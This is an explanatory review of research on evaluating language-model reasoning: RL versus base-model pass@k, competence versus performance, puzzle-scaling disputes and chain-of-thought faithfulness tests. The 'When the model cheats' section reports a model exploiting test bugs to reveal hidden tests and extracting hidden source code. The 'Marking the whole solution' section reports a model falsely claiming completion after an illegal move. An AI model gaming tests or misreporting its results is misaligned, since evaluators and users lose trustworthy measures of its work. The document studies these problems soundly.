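With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts rose to the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images, though the starting models in those tests had usually been trained to follow instructions already.

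They conclude that the training makes correct answers more likely without adding new ways of reasoning, and that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Distillation, which is fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, did expand that range.

Lucky guesses could have produced the crossover, so Yue and colleagues read the working on the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On the school maths benchmark GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with valid working in at least one correct solution. The trained model had also solved 25, with valid working for 23. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, the base model had valid working for 5 of 6 problems (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model for 4 of 6. The numbers are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result.

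Rewarding correct answers can make some problems harder to solve. Wang and colleagues attribute this to polarisation, in which training pushes some success rates towards 100% and lets others fall. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 61%, because the trained model will probably fail the second problem in all 256 attempts.

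According to Dragoi and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2025) reject this reading of the crossover. They regard the base models' lead as an artefact of pass@k and propose counting an answer only when both the reasoning and the result are correct. Dragoi and colleagues agree that pass@k can mislead. On their own probability problems, the original model's lead disappeared once they required success in just 2.5% of attempts.

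*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) repeats the comparison with newer models. The researchers gave 120 AIME problems to Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning. They also built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differ, the hybrid takes the trained model's token.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
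|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model no longer leads at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But the hybrid's results in the last column complicate their conclusion. The hybrid borrowed only about 4% of its tokens, yet at 256 attempts it solved significantly more problems than the trained model. (Its lead over the base model could be chance.) The trained model had therefore learned useful choices that its own pass@256 doesn't reveal. Zhang, Lu and colleagues add that no finite number of attempts can identify every solution a model is able to produce.

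### Knowing how and knowing when

Another way to find out what training adds is to try to rebuild it from parts of the base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, did this for nine pairs of models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters:

1. They collected the reasoning model's traces and used an automatic method to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step.
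2. For each category, they trained a vector for activation steering, which pushes the base model towards that kind of step.
3. They let the base model write the answer. Wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the software added the matching vector.

For the four pairs in which the reasoning model was trained only by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gap in maths scores while steering about 5–12% of the tokens. For the four distilled models, it recovered about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it could already perform, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. Yue and colleagues found a similar contrast using a different method.

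The hybrid relies heavily on the reasoning model, however, which runs alongside it and indicates where to change course. That may be the hardest part of the problem. The low figure for distilled models could also mean that a few vectors are a poor way to represent what those models learned, rather than that they learned something new. A ninth model, QwQ-32B, was trained first on written demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, and the method recovered only about 20% of its gain.

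Timing seems to matter a lot. Zhang, Lu and colleagues noticed that their trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, so they forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places. Its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Forcing it to open with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training.

### The 29 problems that training appeared to fix

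*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 29 GSM8K problems that a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once.

| k | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k before training | 0.235 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

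On these problems, training seems to have made solutions the model could already produce more likely. But Du and colleagues had selected the problems because the model failed them once under greedy decoding, and a single random attempt already succeeded 23.5% of the time (first column). The original model was unreliable on these problems, so it is not surprising that it eventually solved them. With a sample of 29, up to about 10% of such problems could be beyond the original model without any appearing in the sample. Du and colleagues don't report checking the model's working, but guessing is unlikely to explain a 23.5% success rate on questions with open numerical answers.

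Some apparent gains in reasoning are really gains in formatting. Du and colleagues found that short training of a related model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%. When they ignored the format, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. They describe steering the original model as recovering around 80% of the gain from training, but most of what it recovered was the format, so this figure is little evidence about reasoning.

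Solved examples in the prompt provide a better comparison. On GSM8K, they raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, which is harder, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%. Prompting therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement on GSM8K and about a third of it on MATH-500. Du and colleagues also found that 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when answers were scored regardless of format, and they accept this as a modest gain in reasoning.

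### Evidence that training can add ability

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what a commercial model saw in pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether later training taught it something new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that each needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was also right.

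On problems of 2 to 10 operations, training improved accuracy on the first attempt but never raised pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The paper calls the 11-to-14 range the edge of competence.

The model still needed enough relevant examples in pretraining. In another experiment, the researchers set problems in a second kind of story that was rare in the pretraining data. When these stories made up 0.1% of that data or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to them. When they made up 1%, even if only as two-operation problems, the skill carried over to problems of up to 20 operations.

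Wang and colleagues tested whether practising single steps is enough to produce longer chains of reasoning. They invented four symbolic systems so that the models could not have memorised the answers. In one, based on the Enigma machine, each letter stands for a number and the model adds two settings letter by letter. For example, A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Before training, the models failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least 12.5% of the time, and their average success rate on this 22.6% was about 60%.

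The proposed explanation is that errors multiply. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes five steps correctly about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises the rate for all five to about 17%. In the experiment, the product of the single-step success rates predicted success on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had previously done well.

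Curriculum training is meant to push a model beyond its limits. The common training algorithms score each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at or just beyond a model's limit. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times.

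Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the original models had left unsolved, but failed on 38 that the originals had solved.

This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than the title suggests, because the model may have learned the new methods from the teacher's solutions. That would fit with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation expands what a model can solve. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A DeepSeek model built for reasoning scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem and 16.7% with 256, so part of the improvement may come from fixing a set-up that held the model back.

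### What would reconcile the results

Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that the two sides have tested different ranges of difficulty. Pretraining data contain a great deal of ordinary maths and code, so reinforcement learning can only make a model more reliable there. Artificial tasks leave more room for improvement. This explains much of the disagreement but probably not all of it. In the October 2026 study, both versions of Qwen3-4B still failed nearly 40% of the AIME problems after 256 attempts, yet ordinary training produced no gain at that number of attempts, despite the room for improvement. The training problems may have been too easy or too hard, or the loss of variety in the model's answers may have cancelled out any gains.

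Part of the dispute is about the word "new". The model that completes a five-step problem 0.24% of the time has about a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts. If it failed them all, Wang and colleagues would say that training gave it a new ability. The same model has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, which Yue and colleagues consider a realistic number, and if it did, the ability would count as one it already had.

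A more informative experiment would start with models whose pretraining data researchers control, and train them on problems that vary in how far they exceed the models' current abilities. It would test training on teacher-written solutions separately from reinforcement learning, check the models' working, and report the success rate on each problem before and after training. Readers could then see a change such as a rise from 0.24% to 17%, whether they called the ability latent or newly taught.

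### What success in many attempts proves

If a base model produces a correct solution with valid working at least once in 1,000 attempts, and the answer is hard to guess, then the model already had a latent ability to solve that problem before any further training. Failure is weaker evidence, because a model with no successes in 256 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would expect more than 100 successes.

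Training can matter in practice even when the base model succeeds given many attempts, because real work often requires several difficult steps in a row. Suppose a project has five steps, and the base model gets each one right once in 1,000 attempts. It would complete the whole project about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, which is far too rarely to be useful. A trained model that gets each step right 70% of the time would complete it about once in six attempts. However, if the user can check each step before going on to the next, the base model needs only about 1,000 attempts per step, or 5,000 in total.

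## Working out what a right or wrong answer shows about reasoning

Even a careful count of correct answers doesn't show how a model reached them. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored higher on two tests of logical reasoning when prompted to avoid logical reasoning. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) cites this result from Chung and colleagues as a sign that accuracy alone can't show which ability a model used. Wrong answers can mislead too, because a model may fail a logic test for reasons unrelated to logic.

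### Right answers without the reasoning

A model may answer correctly because it remembers the answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that models did worse on the 2025 AIME maths competition than on the 2024 one, although human competitors did better in 2025. This may be because the older problems were in the training data.

A shortcut can also produce a right answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, describe a circuit that helps a base model finish the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". The circuit finds the names, suppresses the one that appears twice and outputs the other, Mary. The same rule would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C, which is the valid conclusion. But it would also give C for "All A are B.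 All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where C doesn't follow. An evaluator who used only problems of the first kind would mistake the rule for logical reasoning.

Base models also give wrong answers that show little about their ability. Their training rewards plausible text, and good textbooks contain wrong answers followed by an explanation of the mistake. A base model that picks the wrong option may be continuing a passage like that. Chan and his co-authors conclude that its output may not be an attempt at a correct answer. The same worry led Harding and Sharadin to test whether a model is trying. Chan and his co-authors think correctness is a fairer standard for models trained to follow instructions.

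### When the model cheats

METR describes a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. A horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model runs for 11 hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depends greatly on how METR scores these runs.

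| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The three rules can give very different success rates. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

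METR usually counts cheating as failure, which measures how often the model does the job as instructed. The resulting estimate of 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A company that needs working software should prefer this estimate. But it may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if METR had closed the loopholes. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would instead make the estimate too high.

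Discarding the runs in which the model cheats measures how well it does when it attempts the task legitimately. Harding and Sharadin discard outputs that aren't directed at the task for much the same reason. The result is fair if the model cheats about equally often on easy and hard tasks. Here, discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the estimate's interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

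If we count cheating as success, we can conclude only that the model can pass this test by some means. Finding the exploits takes some skill, which a security team would want to know about, but it is poor evidence that the model can do nearly seven weeks of ordinary software work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It believes Sol is not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, but it bases this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might have changed the result.

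### Why a capable model may fail

Millière and Rathkopf call the opposite mistake auxiliary oversight. Evaluators make it when they assume that failure always shows a lack of competence and overlook other causes, called auxiliary factors. Animal researchers face the same problem with the mirror test, in which they mark an animal's body and see whether it uses a mirror to find the mark. An animal that recognises itself may still fail because it doesn't care about the mark. Millière and Rathkopf describe three auxiliary factors in language models.

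An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires besides the ability under study. In one comparison, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

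It isn't always clear what counts as auxiliary. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ.) Lewis and Mitchell found that the models' scores fell when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that an unfamiliar alphabet forces the model to count positions, which models do badly unless they can run code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether counting is part of solving the analogy, because if it is, the code does some of the reasoning.

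A test-time computational bottleneck is a limit on how much processing a model can do before it answers. A small token budget is the usual cause, but a model that writes out no reasoning can face the limit too. Huginn, an experimental model, can repeat its internal calculation many times before it writes anything. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, Huginn favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but it switched to "glow sticks" after more.

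Mechanistic interference occurs when one process in a model disrupts another that could do the task. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, the kind used on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The model learned a general method but still did badly on new sums until further training removed the answers it had memorised.

A defender of a model can always blame a failure on some auxiliary factor, so that explanation needs evidence. The best evidence is that the model succeeds when the evaluator changes only that factor, as with Lampinen's examples and Huginn's extra rounds. Interference is harder to confirm this way, because researchers have to find both processes inside the model.

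### Asking about grammar or measuring probabilities

Tests of grammar show how a task demand can hide an ability. To find out whether a model has learned that "every child" takes "has" and not "have", an evaluator could show it a sentence with each verb and ask which is better English. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, point out that to answer correctly, the model must have learned the rule and also be able to report on the sentences. They call this reporting metalinguistic judgement.

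She can avoid it by reading the probabilities that the model computes anyway. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it. "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" differ by one word, so a model that has learned the rule should give the first a higher probability.

Hu and Levy compared this direct method with three styles of prompt. They used three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with up to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models had to do four things:

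- predict the last word of a sentence
- choose the more plausible of two words, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"
- judge whether a single sentence was good English
- choose the better of two sentences

The direct method gave the best results, with a few exceptions in the two tasks about words. Models that scored above chance did better on prompts that showed both sentences together than on prompts that showed one at a time. The further a task or prompt was from plain word prediction, the less closely the model's replies matched its probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar isn't conclusive evidence that it hasn't learned the grammar.

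They suggest that the probabilities represent a model's competence and its replies represent its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects any such distinction for language models. He argues that their behaviour directly reflects their competence and that, unlike people, they can't use more time or resources to recover from an error. His argument is more plausible for a single prediction than for a whole answer, since writing out the steps can greatly improve a model's score.

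Direct measurement suits grammar because the evaluator can compare two nearly identical sentences. It is much less useful for a long solution, which could be worded correctly in thousands of ways. Hu and Levy tested fairly old models, none built for chat, and put no solved examples in the prompts. The method also depends on access to the model's probabilities, which developers can withdraw. OpenAI removed some of that access for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

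### Methods that people don't use

Some critics dismiss a model's success because the model doesn't solve the problem as a person would. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. Millière and Rathkopf would count a model as competent at addition if it learned a general method, even one nothing like carrying digits, but not if it relied on a lookup table, because they care about how general the method is.

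They argue that human thought is a good place to start looking but shouldn't be a requirement. It may seem the only suitable standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and because models learn from text that people wrote.

The reply should satisfy anyone who only wants to know what a model can do, but not a psychologist comparing its methods with people's.

### Testing one rule across many problems

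Jiang and Zhai propose competence-based evaluation to test how general a model's success is. It uses a generator, a program that produces new problems of any size that all depend on the same rule. The evaluation also presents each problem in more than one form without changing the answer.

One test is about the order of people in a line. A generator arranges n people and describes each neighbouring pair, as in "Amy is in front of Bob". It shuffles the n − 1 statements and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The correct answer is yes half the time. A second version rewrites some statements in the opposite direction, as in "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles all the statements again. A model that can apply the rule should get both versions right.

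Jiang and Zhai sort the pairs of answers into three groups:

- R is the share of pairs with both answers right.
- D is the share with both wrong.
- U is the share with exactly one right.

R, D and U add up to 1. The mean accuracy is R + U/2, because a split pair contains one right answer out of two. Agreement between the versions, which Jiang and Zhai call invariance, is R + D.

With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answers 77.5% of the original prompts correctly. Among pairs in which both answers are valid, it gets both versions right in 56.8% (R), exactly one right in 32.7% (U) and both wrong in the remaining 10.5% (D). Its mean accuracy on these pairs is 56.8 + 32.7/2, or about 73%. Because the model gets both versions right in little more than half of the pairs, the 77.5% alone could mislead someone into thinking that it reliably solves about three-quarters of these problems.

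R is also close to what chance would produce at this accuracy. If the model got each version right 73% of the time and the two results were independent, it would get both right about 53% of the time. The rewording may not have caused all of the splits, because Jiang and Zhai used the providers' default sampling settings, so the model might sometimes have given different answers to the same prompt.

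Average scores can stay close even when many individual answers change. Across all lengths, GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original problems and 72% on the rewritten ones, but out of 1,800 pairs, it went from right to wrong on 278 and from wrong to right on 314. Changing "front" and "behind" to "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version from 93.1% to 70.9%, largely because it answered yes too often.

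The method also showed that one model's success was narrow. Jiang and Zhai fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on pairs of words that describe an order, excluding "front" and "behind". The model then scored 100% on the trained pairs but only 56.4% on "front" and "behind", compared with 55.6% before the training and 50% for guessing.

Reasoning before answering helped a lot. The table shows GPT-5.4's results at four levels of reasoning effort, first averaged over lines of 4 to 1,024 people and then for lines of 2,048 people.

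| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024: original | Rewritten | Agreement | 2,048: original | Rewritten | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

At high effort, the model is nearly perfect on problems with up to 1,024 people. At 2,048, it gets 94% of the original problems right but only 65% of the rewritten ones, even though it doesn't run out of tokens. Jiang and Zhai don't attribute the drop to length alone, because the longest problems also arranged the statements differently. Agreement between the two versions at that length is highest at low effort, but this is misleading because about a third of the low-effort pairs were wrong in both versions, assuming all the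 answers were valid.

These results are weaker evidence about chains of reasoning than they seem, because the questions allow a shortcut. The person at the front appears in only one statement, which places her in front of somebody. A model that finds this statement can answer without working through the rest of the line. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this and don't claim to measure multistep inference. A model could fail because it couldn't find the right statement among 1,023. Questions about two people in the middle of the line would remove this particular shortcut.

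Jiang and Zhai's condition for competence is also very strict, because it requires correct answers at every size and in every form. Most people know the rule but would make mistakes with 1,023 shuffled sentences, and Chomsky introduced the term "competence" partly to set such mistakes aside. GPT-5.4's improvement with more reasoning suggests that limited computation caused at least some of the failures.

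### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple also made problems progressively larger, using four puzzles, and came to a bleaker conclusion. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of checkers, and in Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.

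The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the whole list. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi this happened at about eight disks, which need 255 moves. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

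*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, identified a serious error in River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but models had received zero for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version. They argue that their conclusion still holds because most of the models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

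Lawsen also blames limits on output length. At 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits within a budget of 64,000 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks. Lawsen concedes this but suggests that models stop before they reach the limit, and cites one that wrote it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That may explain some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically comes after about 40 of the 255 required moves, and making an illegal move doesn't save space.

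When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits there were too few trials for firm statistics. The program is also a standard exercise that a model could have memorized, so writing it doesn't show that the model could carry out the moves itself.

Later tests support parts of both positions. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still began to fail at around eight disks. But on River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, so the number of pairs alone was a poor guide to difficulty.

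The collapse also appears in newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain size, which varied with the puzzle. They take this as evidence that the models rely on rough patterns, because they would expect accuracy to fall gradually if the models were really using an algorithm.

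Their own arithmetic weakens that inference. They put the chance of completing L moves at about pᴸ, where p is the chance of getting each move right. If p is 99%, the chance of success is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.6% for nine. A model that followed the right algorithm but made occasional random slips would therefore show much the same collapse. This account doesn't fit every result, because it implies that the first error should come at about the same point however many disks there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

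In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution separately from planning by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed. They attribute failures on long versions of simple tasks to mistakes in execution rather than an inability to reason. They also found that models are more likely to make mistakes when their context contains their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer reduced it.

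Shojaee and colleagues had also found that models fail even when given the algorithm, but interpreted this as a limit on reasoning. The two groups agree on much of the evidence but disagree about whether reasoning includes carrying out a known procedure without error. For a user who needs all 255 moves, the model has failed either way. But this failure doesn't show that the model couldn't plan a solution or write a program to carry it out.

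### Marking the whole solution

A model's own report of its result can be badly wrong. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B at the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes 127 moves. The model played correctly for 22 moves, then illegally put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued for another 40 moves and reported that all the disks had reached the target peg. A marker who looked only at the reported final position would have given it full marks. Checking every step catches the illegal move, and it also catches errors that cancel out, as they did in the multiplication of 47 by 36.

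If whole solutions are marked only right or wrong, one with a single wrong move in 1,023 scores the same as nonsense. Shojaee and colleagues therefore also recorded where the first wrong move occurred. In mathematics, markers can give partial credit. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, they award up to seven points for each of six written solutions, and a correct answer without a proof earns few points. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. The competition's markers graded Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its own.

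The problems were new, so the models couldn't have memorised the solutions. These results are therefore much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than the same number of correct final answers would be. But a sound proof isn't enough to tell us how the model found it.

Few evaluators can afford to have experts mark thousands of proofs, but a proof assistant such as Lean can check each step automatically if the model writes the proof in a formal language. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because a model can give a flawless proof of an easier problem.

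## Testing whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A model can write out a sound proof or a correct calculation and still have reached its answer in some other way. It may have reached the answer before writing anything, then produced the kind of working that people usually give. A reasoning trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't read that process directly, so they usually run a narrower test, in which they change or remove part of the trace and see whether the answer changes too.

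Most of these tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One of the questions can illustrate all the tests. In an imaginary country, 30% of people own at least one TV, and 24% of those people own at least four. What percentage of the whole population owns at least four? The options are 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%. The model restated the two figures, multiplied 0.24 by 0.3, and correctly chose 7.2%.

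### Cutting the trace short

In the truncation test, researchers cut the reasoning trace off after each sentence in turn and make the model answer from what is left, which is called forced answering. If the answer is the same as with the full trace, the model didn't need the missing sentences to reach it.

Suppose the researchers cut the TV trace just before the multiplication, and the model still answers 7.2%. This shows only that the model could reach the answer without writing that step. It doesn't show when the model worked out the answer on the original run, or whether it used the written step then. The model may not even have had the answer before the cut, since it could have done the multiplication during the forward pass that produced the forced answer. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because a sudden demand for an answer may confuse a model that would otherwise have reached the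 original answer.

Lanham and colleagues plot how often the answer matches the original against how much of the trace remains, and report the area above the curve. An area of 0 means that cutting the trace never changes the answer. They use the same measure for inserted mistakes, the next test. These are their results for five of the eight sets:

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Area, truncation | Area, inserted mistakes |
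|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The TV question comes from AQuA, where the full trace changes the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On the three sets of school science questions, it changes the answer less than 10% of the time. Answers can also depend on the trace when it barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, the trace raises accuracy by only one point, but AQuA is the only set where the answers depend on it more.

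Larger models seem to depend on their traces less. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues also found that, in addition problems, the trace mattered less for larger models and easier sums. This is probably because a strong model can answer easy questions without writing anything, which makes its trace unnecessary but not necessarily inaccurate.

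Truncation is a poor guide to whether an individual trace is faithful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared several methods against two benchmarks that label traces as faithful or unfaithful. With a Qwen3 model, truncation's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful traces) ranged from 51% to 72% depending on the questions, while guessing would give 50%. Some of the labels may be wrong, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

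### Inserting a mistake

Lanham and colleagues also had a second model rewrite one sentence of the trace so that it contained a mistake. The original model then continued from there and answered. In the TV question, the new sentence gave the share of TV owners with at least four TVs as 20% instead of 24%. The model used the altered sentence, since it took 20% of 30%, got 6%, and chose 4.67%.

The test could have missed the mistake's effect in this example. 6% wasn't an option, so the model had to choose another answer, and the nearest was 7.2%. If it had chosen 7.2%, its answer would have matched the original and the researchers would have recorded no effect, even though the mistake had changed the calculation. A model that notices the mistake and corrects it will also seem to ignore its trace, although it had to read the trace to find the mistake. Reasoning models may be especially likely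 to do this because they often go back over earlier steps.

A changed answer can also mislead. It shows that the model follows text someone else inserted in its trace, but doesn't prove that the model relied on its own sentence the first time. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible, so up to a fifth may not have been.

### Rewording the trace or replacing it with dots

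A trace might help a model in a way that no reader could see, for example if the model stored information in its choice of words or punctuation. To check for this, Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question. They didn't have it reword the end because the end usually states the answer. The original model then wrote the rest of the trace and answered. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every set of questions, so the exact wording probably didn't matter much.

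In the TV question, a paraphrase might change the opening of the trace to "Three in ten people have a TV, and 24% of that group have four or more." If the model still gets 7.2%, it didn't need the original wording. But a model that ignores its trace would also pass this test, so the result means little unless another test has shown that the trace matters. A code that depends on the order of the facts could also survive rewording. And a careless paraphrase that drops an intermediate result could lower accuracy even when there is no code.

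Another possibility is that the model benefits from the extra computation involved in writing the text, not from its content. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the trace with rows of dots. With the dots, their model did no better than when it answered immediately, and it did slightly worse on some question sets, perhaps because such text was rare in its training data.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses dots to judge individual traces. It replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and compares the new answer with the old one:

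score = 1 if the answer changes, 0 if it stays the same

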